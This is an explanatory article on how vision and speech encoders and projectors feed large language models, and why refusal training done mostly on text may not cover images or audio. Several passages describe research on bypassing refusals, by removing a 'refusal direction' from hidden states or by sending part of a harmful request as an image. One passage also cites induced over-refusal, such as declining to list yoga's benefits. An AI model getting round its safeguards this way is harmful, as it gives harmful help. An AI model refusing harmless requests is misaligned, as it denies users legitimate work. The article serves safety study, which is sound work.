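# Modality encoders: how speech and images enter a large language model, and why safeguards trained on text may not cover them

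## How a language model takes in text and learns to refuse

A modality is a kind of input, such as text, images or speech, and a multimodal model accepts more than one. A modality encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a recording into a list of vectors that a large language model, a network trained to predict text, can process. Many widely used chat assistants now accept images, and some accept speech. Developers train these assistants to refuse harmful requests, but have done most of that training on text. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that refuse a harmful request in writing often answer the same request when part of it arrives as an image. Explaining this requires knowing how a language model processes text and what changes inside it when it learns to refuse.

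### From a sentence to a prediction

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text such as "The cat sat on the" into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word usually makes one token and a rare word several. Some tokenizers split numbers too, so the year 1776 becomes four tokens in Gemma 4, Google's family of open models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives Gemma 4's vocabulary size as 262,000 entries. Each entry has an index that identifies a row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. In the largest Gemma 4 model, the table holds 1.41 billion numbers, or about 5,400 per token. The embedding of "cat" is the same in every sentence.

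Context comes in through the layers, of which a small model such as Gemma 2 2B has 26. At each position in the sentence the model holds one vector, called the hidden state, which starts out as the token's embedding. Every layer then adds something to it in two steps:

hidden state ← hidden state + attention(this position and all earlier ones)

hidden state ← hidden state + MLP(hidden state)

Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network, processes each position separately. In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at "sat" can carry information about "cat" but not about "on", and only the last position can draw on the whole sentence.

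After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into one score for each entry in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Here "mat" might get a high probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A chat model writes everything this way, including refusals. It receives each user's message inside a template, with special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Researchers who study refusal usually measure the hidden states at these tokens because they come after the whole request and before the first word of the answer.

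### The input space and the part of it that text uses

Gemma 2 2B represents each token as an embedding of 2,304 numbers, which is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Its vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, according to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), so text can supply only 256,000 different points at any one position. These token embeddings fill very little of the input space, which is the space of all vectors that the model can receive.

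The embeddings also fill the input space unevenly. *Chaos in reason* (2026) estimated the correlation dimension of a vocabulary of about 150,000 embeddings, which measures how fast the number of neighbours around a point grows as the search radius increases. The estimate was well below the value for random vectors in the same space. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues, 2026) ranked the 2,304 directions of Gemma 2 2B's input space by how heavily the embeddings use them, then checked the ranking on embeddings that had been set aside. The top 64 directions, fewer than 3 percent of the total, accounted for 27.9 percent of the embeddings' summed squared length, slightly more than the entire bottom half. The model's layers turn embeddings into hidden states that match no entry in the vocabulary, but text still produces only some of the hidden states the model could hold.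 Text space means the region that text occupies, both at the input and in the layers above.

An input vector doesn't have to come from the table, because the layers can add and multiply any 2,304 numbers. Researchers have supplied their own vectors since at least 2021, according to *Progressive Cramming* (2026). Li and Liang put learned vectors, which they called virtual tokens, in front of a text to steer a frozen model, one whose weights stay unchanged. On text-generation tasks, this matched full retraining while adjusting 0.1 percent as many parameters. Lester and colleagues then placed such vectors only at the input and found that the performance gap with full retraining closed as models grew.

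*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) divides a typical multimodal model into three parts. An encoder turns raw pixels or sound into a sequence of vectors describing the content. A projector, a small trained module also called a connector or adapter, converts those vectors to the size and form that the language model accepts. The language model then receives them in one sequence with the embeddings of the user's words. *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 125 such models, found that most developers keep the language model frozen or tune it only lightly, which saves money and preserves what the model learned in earlier training.

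An and colleagues say that projectors map features into "the language embedding space", and other writers speak of mapping images or sound into text space. Such phrases can mean two different things. One is that the vectors have the right size. Each vector must contain the right number of values, and its geometric length can matter too. Kielian and colleagues measured an average embedding length of 1.03 in one small Qwen model and 80.7 in Gemma 2 2B. In one experiment, they replaced 82,663 of the word embeddings in Gemma 3 4B, about a third of its vocabulary, with embeddings converted from another company's model. Those common tokens made up at least 79 percent of the text in the tests that followed. When the new embeddings had the correct length, the altered model scored 77.48 percent on a test of everyday physical reasoning, compared with 78.73 percent for the original. Its score fell to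 chance when the embeddings kept the same directions but had a length of one.

The other meaning is that the vectors lie close to word embeddings, but a projector can work without achieving this. Kielian and colleagues trained a one-layer projector from a speech encoder into Gemma 2 2B, a model trained on text alone, and kept both the encoder and the language model frozen. They then compared 12,000 of the resulting speech vectors with 163,983 word embeddings, using the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The speech vectors were about as long as the word embeddings but pointed in different directions. A word's nearest neighbour among the other words had a median cosine of 0.628, while a speech vector's nearest word had a median of only 0.120 to 0.135, and no speech vector had a cosine above 0.189 with any word. The frozen model still transcribed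 clean recordings with a word error rate of 3.24 percent, which shows that a language model can make good use of vectors far from any word embedding. The experiment covered only read English speech and two speech encoders, so other projectors may behave differently.

### How examples teach a model to refuse

Developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests after its main training, and the simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests with example answers, mix in harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjust the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token of the example response, given the request and the tokens before it. The model learns to predict refusals after harmful requests in the same way it learned to predict how other text continues.

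A language model can learn to refuse from surprisingly few examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, in which a training set with about 5 percent refusals was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts.

Current practice is more elaborate. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company gave a model its safety policy and a request, then sampled several answers with their reasoning. A language model acting as judge discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the remaining examples so that the reasoning no longer recited the policy. Reflection AI then trained Beam on these examples without including the policy, so that Beam would have to reason its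 way to a refusal without being shown the rules. Safety examples still made up only 1.6 percent of this fine-tuning set.

Reinforcement learning came next. The model wrote answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The judge passed responses to harmful requests if they refused or redirected the conversation, and responses to harmless requests only if they actually answered. Safety tasks had a weight of 5 percent in the overall mix, with one harmless request for every five harmful ones.

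The harmless requests guard against over-refusal, in which a model declines requests that do no harm. Beam's figures suggest that it is hard to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Reinforcement learning raised the safety-trained version's refusal rate for harmful requests by 8.3 percent in relative terms, and lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5 percent. When Reflection AI merged this version with one trained for capability, refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4 percent and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9 percent. In the company's tests, the released model refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

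All these methods train the model on examples. Nobody can write out every harmful request in advance, so the safeguard depends on the model extending a limited set of refusals to requests not in the training data. Few of these examples involve images or speech. D'Incà and colleagues note that multimodal models typically inherit their safety from the language model and get little safety training of their own, because unsafe multimodal examples are substantially harder to collect than unsafe text. Safeguards for images and speech lack examples more than they lack rules. The policies that Google DeepMind lists for Gemma 4 concern what the model produces, such as instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, so they apply regardless of the form of the request.

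### The refusal direction

Refusal training leaves a trace in the hidden states that researchers can measure. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer, and at each of the template tokens that follow the instruction, they averaged the hidden states for the harmful group, did the same for the harmless group, and took the difference. D'Incà and colleagues follow the same recipe but keep only the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. That gives the usual definition:

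r = (mean hidden state of refused requests) − (mean hidden state of answered requests)

refusal direction = r / ‖r‖

Dividing by ‖r‖, the length of r, scales the vector to length one. Suppose hidden states had two dimensions instead of thousands. If refused requests averaged (5, 4) and answered ones averaged (2, 0), the difference r would be (3, 4), which has length 5, so the refusal direction would be (0.6, 0.8). To find how far a new request lies along that direction, one multiplies each entry of its hidden state by the matching entry of the direction and adds the products. This gives 6.2 for the average refused request and 1.2 for the average answered one.

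A difference between two averages might be only a by-product of refusal, or might reflect another difference between the two sets of requests, so interventions give better evidence. When Arditi and colleagues added r to the hidden states during harmless requests, the models began to refuse them. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the direction of r from the hidden states, the models answered harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports a similar result in eight models. Moving the hidden states one way along each model's own direction raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39, and moving them the other way lowered it by 0.09 to 0.28. Random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most 0.02.

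Zhang and colleagues build their version of the refusal direction from text requests alone, because some multimodal models refuse too few image requests to give a stable average. They also estimate a refusal boundary, the distance along that direction beyond which the model usually refuses.

Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 refusal directions and found that the typical style of refusal varied with the direction. In one style, the model responds that it cannot do the task. A more serious complication is that detecting harm and refusing appear to be separate processes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, so the two are nearly at right angles.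 A model could therefore detect that a request is harmful and still answer it. A low score along the refusal direction suggests that a model is unlikely to refuse, but does not show whether it detected the harm.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that the refusal direction carries over from one language to another. But text requests in different languages all reach the model as rows of the same embedding table, and the model's main training consisted largely of sequences of those rows. An encoder and a projector turn a photograph or a recording into vectors that may lie far from every row. A safeguard learned on text may not apply to these vectors. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a failure on such inputs would mean that the safety mechanism is missing for them or that it is intact but bypassed.

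## How images are encoded and projected into a language model

Most models that accept images use a separate encoder. *Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes the typical design as an encoder, a connector and a language model, although some recent models, such as Gemma 4 12B, have no separate encoder.

The best reason to keep a pretrained encoder is that its vision training is already done. At OpenAI, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a family of image encoders called CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures. The largest vision transformer took 12 days on 256 GPUs, or about 74,000 GPU-hours. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, reused that encoder in LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about pictures. Training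 the connector took about six hours on eight GPUs, and tuning the connector and language model together took another 20 hours, for a total of about 208 GPU-hours. Training the encoder took roughly 350 times as many GPU-hours, and the faster GPUs used for LLaVA-1.5 explain only a small part of that difference.

Developers can also upgrade the encoder and the language model separately. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) kept its connector design fixed and tried several encoders and language models. A larger encoder raised accuracy on one test of questions about pictures from 49.7 to 52.3 percent, and in another pairing a larger language model raised it from 63.0 to 65.0 percent. Each new pairing needs a newly trained connector, but training one takes less compute than training an encoder or a language model.

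### The vision transformer

The encoder in most of these systems is a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to pieces of a picture instead of pieces of text, with as few other changes as possible.

The software first cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of H by W pixels, cut into patches P pixels wide, gives

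N = (H × W) / P²

patches. The CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 takes pictures 336 pixels square and cuts them into 14-pixel patches, so there are 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes a list of 588 numbers.

In the next step, the linear embedding, the encoder multiplies each list by the same learned matrix, E, to get a vector of the encoder's working width, here 1,024. This step does the job of the embedding table for text, but without a table or a fixed vocabulary. A slightly different patch gets a slightly different vector, so the number of possible inputs has no practical limit.

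The encoder then adds a learned position vector, because otherwise it would have no record of where each patch came from:

zᵢ = E xᵢ + pᵢ

xᵢ is the list of pixel values for patch i, and pᵢ is the vector for its position. At the start of training, the position vectors contain no information about rows and columns, so the network has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried position vectors with the two-dimensional layout built in, and found no significant gain.

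After that, the layers do much the same as those of a language model:

zᵢ ← zᵢ + attention(all patches)

zᵢ ← zᵢ + MLP(zᵢ)

The main difference is that each patch can attend to the whole picture, while a word in a chat model can attend only to earlier words. After a few layers, the vector for a patch showing part of an ear may also carry information about the dog it belongs to. The large version of the network has 24 layers and 307 million weights. The network also processes one extra learned vector alongside the patches, whose final state serves as a summary of the picture.

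Capturing finer detail takes more computation. Halving the width and height of the patches, or doubling those of the picture, produces four times as many vectors, so attention compares 16 times as many pairs. According to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the encoder in InternVL3.5 uses 448×448-pixel pictures and the one in Gemma 3 uses 896×896-pixel pictures, both with 14×14-pixel patches. These sizes give 1,024 and 4,096 patches, respectively. Qwen2.5-VL reduces the computation by letting patches attend only within local windows in 28 of its encoder's 32 layers.

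The vision transformer also needs a great many pictures to train, which is another reason to reuse an existing one. Older vision networks have a built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together. Vision transformers lack it, and those trained on the 1.3 million pictures of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, scored a few percentage points below older networks of similar size. Dosovitskiy and colleagues saw the full benefit of the larger versions only with 303 million pictures.

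### Learning from captions with CLIP and SigLIP

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained mainly on pictures labelled from a fixed list of categories, with about 18,000 categories in the largest set. Radford and colleagues instead used captions from the internet, which can describe far more than any such list. They first trained a network to write each picture's caption, but it learned slowly because people might say almost anything about a picture. A simpler network that predicted only which words the caption contained, ignoring their order, learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times as fast. Training a network only to match captions to pictures made learning another four times as fast.

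This is contrastive training. CLIP has an image encoder and a separate, fairly small text encoder. For a batch of N pictures and their N captions, the image encoder produces a vector uᵢ for each picture and the text encoder a vector vⱼ for each caption, all scaled to length one. The product uᵢ·vⱼ is then the cosine between picture i and caption j. A softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to one, gives the probability that caption j belongs to picture i:

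p(caption j | picture i) = exp(s uᵢ·vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(s uᵢ·vₖ)

The multiplier s is learned, and controls how strongly a difference in cosine affects the probability. The same formula with the roles exchanged gives the probability of each picture for a given caption. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, averages the two directions:

loss = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [log p(caption i | picture i) + log p(picture i | caption i)]

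Suppose a batch holds only two captioned pictures, one of a dog and one of a bus. The dog picture has a cosine similarity of 0.35 with its own caption and 0.21 with the bus caption. CLIP multiplies these similarities by a factor that starts at about 14.3, which gives scores of about 5 and 3 and a probability of about 0.88 for the right caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the network had to match each picture to one of that many captions.

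The resulting encoder sorted ImageNet's photographs into their categories with 76.2 percent accuracy by comparing each one with short texts such as "A photo of a dog", without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training examples. It was much weaker at counting objects or judging the distance to the nearest car. A language model can also be connected to an encoder trained on pictures alone, such as DINOv2 in *SAVERA* (2026).

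Many newer models use an encoder from the SigLIP family. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the choice among all captions with a separate yes-or-no question for every possible pair:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ(mᵢⱼ (s uᵢ·vⱼ + b))

Here mᵢⱼ is 1 if picture i and caption j belong together and −1 if they don't, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a score into a probability. Because nearly all pairs are mismatched, the learned number b starts at −10. This gives a pair with a cosine of zero an initial match probability of about 0.00005, close to the true share of matches in a batch of 32,768, which is 0.00003. Without b, every such pair would start with a match probability of 0.5, and the first training steps would go toward correcting that.

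CLIP's softmax needs the scores for the whole batch before it can compute any one probability. SigLIP's loss handles each pair separately, so a batch takes less memory and is easier to split across many chips. Zhai and colleagues found SigLIP's loss clearly better than the softmax in batches of fewer than about 16,000 pairs. The difference shrank in larger batches, and neither method improved much beyond about 32,000. After five days of training on 32 chips, SigLIP reached 73.4 percent on the ImageNet test.

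Both losses train the network to rank the right caption above wrong ones, but they don't require a picture and its caption to have the same embedding. If every cosine in a batch fell by 0.2, CLIP's probabilities would not change, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. In SigLIP, a change in the bias b could offset the drop. Pictures and captions can therefore lie in separate regions of the shared space even when the loss is low. This separation is called a modality gap, and *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that CLIP and SigLIP both have one.

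CLIP's loss compares one summary vector per picture with the output of CLIP's own text encoder, not with anything in the language model of a multimodal system. LLaVA-1.5 leaves out that text encoder. Instead of the summary vector, it uses the 576 patch vectors from the image encoder's second-to-last layer, as *OnceSelect* (2026) describes. CLIP's training never compared those vectors directly with text. They also have no particular relation to the embeddings of Vicuna, the chat model that receives them, so a projector has to map them into Vicuna's embedding space.

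### Projectors that keep every patch

The original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, used the simplest projector possible, a single matrix:

hᵢ = W zᵢ

Each patch vector zᵢ has 1,024 numbers. If the language model's embeddings have 4,096, W has about 4.2 million weights. The result hᵢ is a visual token, a vector that represents one patch and takes up one position in the language model's input sequence. W projects every patch separately. Because W is linear and takes only 1,024 numbers as input, its outputs lie in a subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions within the 4,096-dimensional embedding space.

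LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer MLP:

hᵢ = W₂ GELU(W₁ zᵢ + b₁) + b₂

GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. It lets the projector compute functions that a single matrix cannot. W₁ has 1,024 × 4,096 weights, about 4.2 million, and W₂ has 4,096 × 4,096, about 16.8 million. Including the two bias vectors, the projector has 20,979,712 weights, far fewer than the 300 million in the encoder or the 7 billion in the language model.

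The second layer helped only a little. When Liu and colleagues replaced the matrix with the MLP and changed nothing else, the score on MME, a test of yes-or-no questions about pictures, rose from 1,323.8 to 1,355.2. Adding one set of question-and-answer training data had earlier raised it from 809.6 to 1,197.0.

Keeping every patch mainly adds work for the language model, which has to process 576 extra positions in every layer. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that one picture can produce thousands of visual tokens at higher resolutions. An encoder trained at 336 pixels also can't take a larger picture directly. For a high-resolution version of LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues cut the picture into tiles, encoded each separately, and added a shrunken copy of the whole picture to restore the overall view. This preserves small text but makes the sequence even longer.

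### Projectors that shorten the sequence

Merging neighbouring patches is the mildest way to reduce the number of positions an image takes up. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses a two-layer MLP to turn each 2 × 2 square of patch vectors into one visual token. This would reduce LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens to 144. Fitting four patches into one vector may lose fine detail, but the tokens still form a grid, and a larger image still gets more of them.

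Learned queries compress much harder. A query is a learned vector that is the same for every picture. Through cross-attention, it scores all the patch vectors and collects a weighted average of their content:

output of query k = Σᵢ aₖᵢ V zᵢ

The weights aₖᵢ sum to one and depend on how well patch i matches query k, and V is a learned matrix. The number of outputs equals the number of queries, whatever the size of the picture. The resampler in *Flamingo* (2022), a DeepMind model, has 64 queries. The Q-Former in BLIP-2, a Salesforce model, has 32, each with 768 numbers. For a 224-pixel picture, it receives 257 vectors of width 1,024, including the summary vector, so it reduces 263,168 numbers to 24,576. The Q-Former has 188 million parameters, about nine times as many as LLaVA-1.5's projector.

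Li and colleagues consider this bottleneck an advantage because, they say, it passes on the most useful visual information and removes what is irrelevant, leaving the language model less to learn. But relevance depends on the question, and BLIP-2's Q-Former compresses the image without access to the question. A later model, InstructBLIP, also gives the Q-Former the user's instruction. *MS-Resampler* (2026) observes that when the encoder and language model are both frozen, the projector determines what visual information gets through. The language model cannot use a detail the projector drops, either to answer a question or to refuse a request.

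Experiments have given mixed results on whether compression helps. In tests on the smallest Flamingo model, replacing the resampler with an MLP lowered the overall score from 70.7 to 66.6. But LLaVA-1.5, whose projector learned from 558,000 captioned pictures, beat models with learned queries that had trained on far more. On VizWiz, a set of questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs, LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.0, compared with 34.5 for InstructBLIP (trained on 129 million pictures) and 35.2 for Qwen-VL (1.4 billion). Qwen-VL did better at reading text in pictures, scoring 63.8 to LLaVA-1.5's 58.2.

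The Flamingo comparison is better controlled because it changed only the connector, but it tested connectors that feed a different kind of language model. LLaVA-1.5 differed from the models it was compared with in resolution, training data and whether the language model was tuned at all. Its results show that a good model doesn't need learned queries, but they don't show that learned queries are worse. In May 2026, *LLaVA-UHD v4* still described the trade-off between detail and length as unresolved.

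### Cross-attention inside the language model

Flamingo's visual vectors never enter the input sequence. The sequence contains only text, and new layers inserted between the language model's own layers bring in the picture:

hidden state ← hidden state + tanh(α) × cross-attention(hidden state, visual vectors)

At each text position, the model scores the visual vectors and adds a weighted mixture of their content to the hidden state. A small network then makes a second addition. Each addition is multiplied by its own gate, tanh(α), a learned number between −1 and 1. Because α starts at zero, both gates do too, so the enlarged model initially gives exactly the same output as the original. Removing the gates lowered the smallest Flamingo model's overall score from 70.7 to 66.5.

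This keeps the text sequence short but makes the model larger. The largest Flamingo has 80 billion weights, of which Li and colleagues count 10.2 billion as trained. Using fewer of the new layers saves computation but lowers quality. When the smallest Flamingo had a new layer at every fourth layer instead of at every layer, a training step took 1.02 seconds instead of 1.74, and the score fell from 70.7 to 68.8.

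Meta chose the same spacing for the image version of Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the new cross-attention layers add about 100 billion weights to the largest model's 405 billion. Images in the training data averaged 2,308 tokens and their accompanying text 192, so putting both in one sequence would have made it much longer. Llama 3.2 Vision, which Meta released later, also takes in images through cross-attention, while LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 put visual tokens into the prompt, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains.

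Meta's engineers also found that contrastive training fails to preserve exactly where things are in a picture, so they took vectors from five of the encoder's intermediate layers as well as the last one. They added eight layers to the encoder and kept training it along with the cross-attention layers, which helped most with reading text in pictures.

### The combined sequence and the captioning loss

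Suppose that a user of LLaVA-1.5 sends a photograph of a cat and asks what animal it shows. The encoder turns the photograph into 576 vectors of width 1,024, and the projector converts them to 576 vectors of width 4,096. As *Imp* (2024) describes, the software then joins them to the embeddings of the words:

h₁, h₂, …, h₅₇₆, t₁, t₂, …, tₘ

Here t₁ to tₘ are the embeddings of the question, and the embeddings of the chat template come before and after this sequence. If the question has ten tokens, the photograph fills more than 98 percent of the sequence's positions. The language model applies the same layers to all positions and predicts the token that follows the last one.

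To train the projector, developers use pictures with captions. They give the model the picture and a request to describe it briefly, then measure how well it predicts the caption y₁, …, y_L:

loss = −Σₗ log p(yₗ | h₁, …, h₅₇₆, t₁, …, tₘ, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁)

If the model gives the word "cat" a probability of 0.5 where it appears in the caption, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.11. The loss sums these terms over the caption's tokens only, so the model isn't trained to predict the request or the picture.

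*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) showed that this works even if the language model's weights stay fixed. Training software works backwards through the frozen layers to calculate how a small change in each visual vector would affect the loss. It then adjusts only the weights that produced those vectors.

No term in this loss compares a visual vector with a word embedding. The loss falls whenever the caption becomes more probable, so vectors near the embedding of "cat" might lower it, and so might vectors far from any word embedding. *Visual Instruction Tuning* describes this stage as "training a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM". The comparison is useful but can mislead, because a projector can output any vector, whereas a text tokenizer picks from a fixed list. Kielian and colleagues trained a speech projector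 whose vectors were far from every word embedding, and the language model still transcribed the speech accurately.

The projector also learns to pass on mainly the details that captions tend to mention, because passing on others does little to reduce the loss. Ordinary captions contain no refusals, so this training gives the model no practice in declining requests.

### What developers freeze, and when

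The main designs differ in which parts they train at each stage.

| Model and stage | Encoder | Connecting module | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen (2021) | trained from scratch | trained | frozen |
| Flamingo (2022) | frozen | trained | frozen |
| BLIP-2 (2023), stage 1 | frozen | trained | not yet attached |
| BLIP-2, stage 2 | frozen | trained | frozen |
| LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 (2023), stage 1 | frozen | trained | frozen |
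| LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, stage 2 | frozen | trained | trained |
| Llama 3 with images (2024) | trained | trained | frozen |
| Qwen3-VL (2025), stage 0 | frozen | trained | frozen |
| Qwen3-VL, stages 1 to 3 | trained | trained | trained |

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues' system, Frozen, turned each picture into two vectors and placed them in front of the text, as earlier researchers had done with learned virtual tokens. They trained its encoder on about three million captioned pictures. With no examples to follow, the system correctly answered 29.5 percent of a set of questions about pictures. When they also tuned the language model, the score dropped to 24.0 percent, which they attributed to having far less caption data than the text the language model had learned from. A version trained with blacked-out pictures scored 26.2 percent, so most of the correct answers needed no picture.

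Flamingo confirmed on a much larger scale that freezing the language model helps. It used a contrastively trained image encoder, and its data included 1.8 billion captioned images and text and images from 43 million webpages. Tuning the language model along with the new layers lowered the smallest version's score from 70.7 to 62.7.

BLIP-2 reduced the computation needed for training by preparing its connector, the Q-Former, before attaching the language model. In the first stage, the Q-Former learns to match pictures with captions, tell true pairs from false ones, and write captions. In the second stage, it feeds its outputs into a frozen language model and is trained on the captioning loss. BLIP-2 scored 65.0 percent on questions about pictures, compared with 56.3 percent for the largest Flamingo model, which had 54 times as many trained weights.

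InstructBLIP kept its language model frozen and trained only its Q-Former to follow instructions. When a user asked whether a picture was unusual and requested a detailed explanation, its output was "yes". Liu and colleagues attributed this short reply partly to ambiguous prompts in the training data and partly to the frozen language model, because 32 visual tokens then had to control the reply's length.

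LLaVA therefore tunes the language model in its second stage. GPT-4 accepted only text at the time, so the developers gave it captions and the coordinates of objects in pictures, and it wrote 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises to use as training data. On a test of 90 questions, LLaVA's answers earned 85.1 percent of the marks given to GPT-4, which worked from written descriptions of the pictures. Without the second stage, the language model still had access to the pictures through a projector trained on captions, but its answers earned only 21.5 percent.

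Meta also kept Llama 3's language model frozen, which left text-only performance intact, but it swapped the model's weights partway through training. It first trained the cross-attention layers around the base model, before any chat training. It then replaced the base model's weights with those of the finished chat model and continued training only the image encoder and the cross-attention layers.

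### A current system

Qwen3-VL follows the three-part plan, but little of it stays frozen during training. Its encoder comes from the SigLIP-2 family, and the Qwen team trained it further to accept pictures at their original size and shape. In stage 0, the team trained only the module that merges patches, using about 67 billion tokens of captioned pictures, visual knowledge and text in images. It then trained the whole model on roughly 2.1 trillion more. Stage 0, which resembles LLaVA's first stage, thus accounted for about 3 percent of the total. An and colleagues found that most developers leave the language model frozen or tune it lightly, but Qwen3-VL's language model was trained in every stage after stage 0. The team mixed in text without pictures to preserve the model's command of language.

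Images also enter Qwen3-VL in more than one place. Besides the usual visual tokens in the input sequence, the model takes vectors from three different depths of the encoder, passes each set through its own projector, and adds the results to the visual tokens' hidden states in the first three layers of the language model. This technique, called DeepStack, supplies visual detail that the encoder's last layer may have lost, without lengthening the sequence. As a result, the visual tokens' hidden states depend on the image in ways that no choice of input vectors alone can account for.

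The team then taught the model to follow instructions with about 1.2 million examples, two-thirds of which included pictures or video. They filtered out examples that might produce harmful content, but filtering alone does not add examples of refusals. Next, the smaller models learned to imitate stronger models' answers using text alone, which improved their reasoning about both pictures and text. The final stage was reinforcement learning on both kinds of task.

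## How speech is encoded and projected into a language model

Speech usually enters a language model as images do, through an encoder and a projector. But while LLaVA-1.5 turns every photograph into 576 vectors, a recording may last two seconds or ten hours, and the order of its sounds determines the words. Tone of voice also carries meaning, and is often the only sign of whether "That's great" is sincere or sarcastic. Developers therefore have to decide how far to shorten the sequence and how much of the speaker's manner to keep. Their design also determines whether a spoken request reaches the language model as ordinary word embeddings, as vectors of another kind, or as a mixture.

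### From waveform to spectrogram

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, uses 16,000 of them a second, so ten seconds of speech become 160,000 numbers. One measurement contains almost no information about the word it belongs to.

The software therefore converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the settings that most later systems share. The software takes windows of 25 milliseconds, or 400 measurements, and starts a new window every 10 milliseconds. For each window it computes the energy in 80 frequency bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, following the mel scale, which roughly matches human hearing. The software then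 takes the logarithm of each energy, which compresses the difference between loud and quiet sounds.

The result is a log-mel spectrogram. Ten seconds of speech give about 1,000 frames of 80 numbers each, half as many numbers as in the waveform. Pitch, loudness and pauses all affect the spectrogram, so it still contains most of the information about how the words were spoken. Gemma 4 12B skips this step and takes raw audio as input.

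### Whisper's encoder

Whisper's encoder begins with two convolution layers, which slide along the spectrogram and combine each frame with its neighbours. The second layer moves two frames at a time, which halves the sequence to one vector per 20 milliseconds, or 500 vectors for ten seconds. The encoder then adds a fixed position vector to each one and passes the results through transformer layers much like those of a vision transformer. The largest Whisper model has 32 of these layers in its encoder and uses vectors of 1,280 numbers.

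Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for LLM with Strong ASR Capacity*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024) padded every recording to that length because they found that results were worse without padding. A ten-second clip therefore produces 1,500 vectors, of which 500 cover the speech.

A second network, the decoder, uses the encoder's vectors to write the transcript one token at a time. OpenAI trained the two together on 680,000 hours of internet audio with matching text, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. Because the decoder had to produce every word in order, training pushed Whisper's encoder to preserve the wording across the whole sequence of vectors, whereas CLIP's training used only one summary vector per picture. Developers of multimodal models often keep the encoder and discard the decoder.

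### The audio encoders of Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3.5-Omni

Whisper produces fifty vectors a second, far more than the language model needs for the words. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a replacement for Whisper, the Audio Transformer. The team trained it from scratch on 20 million hours of audio, about 30 times as much as was used for Whisper. Of this audio, 80 percent was Chinese and English speech with machine-made transcripts, 10 percent was speech in other languages, and 10 percent came from general audio-understanding tasks. OpenAI had tried to filter machine-made transcripts out of Whisper's data because earlier research found that they could harm translation systems, but human transcripts for 20 million hours would be very hard to obtain.

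The new encoder shortens the spectrogram eightfold before its attention layers. Each output vector covers 80 milliseconds of speech, so the encoder produces 12.5 vectors a second. During training, the team varied how far attention could reach, from one to eight seconds, so that the model can process speech as it arrives.

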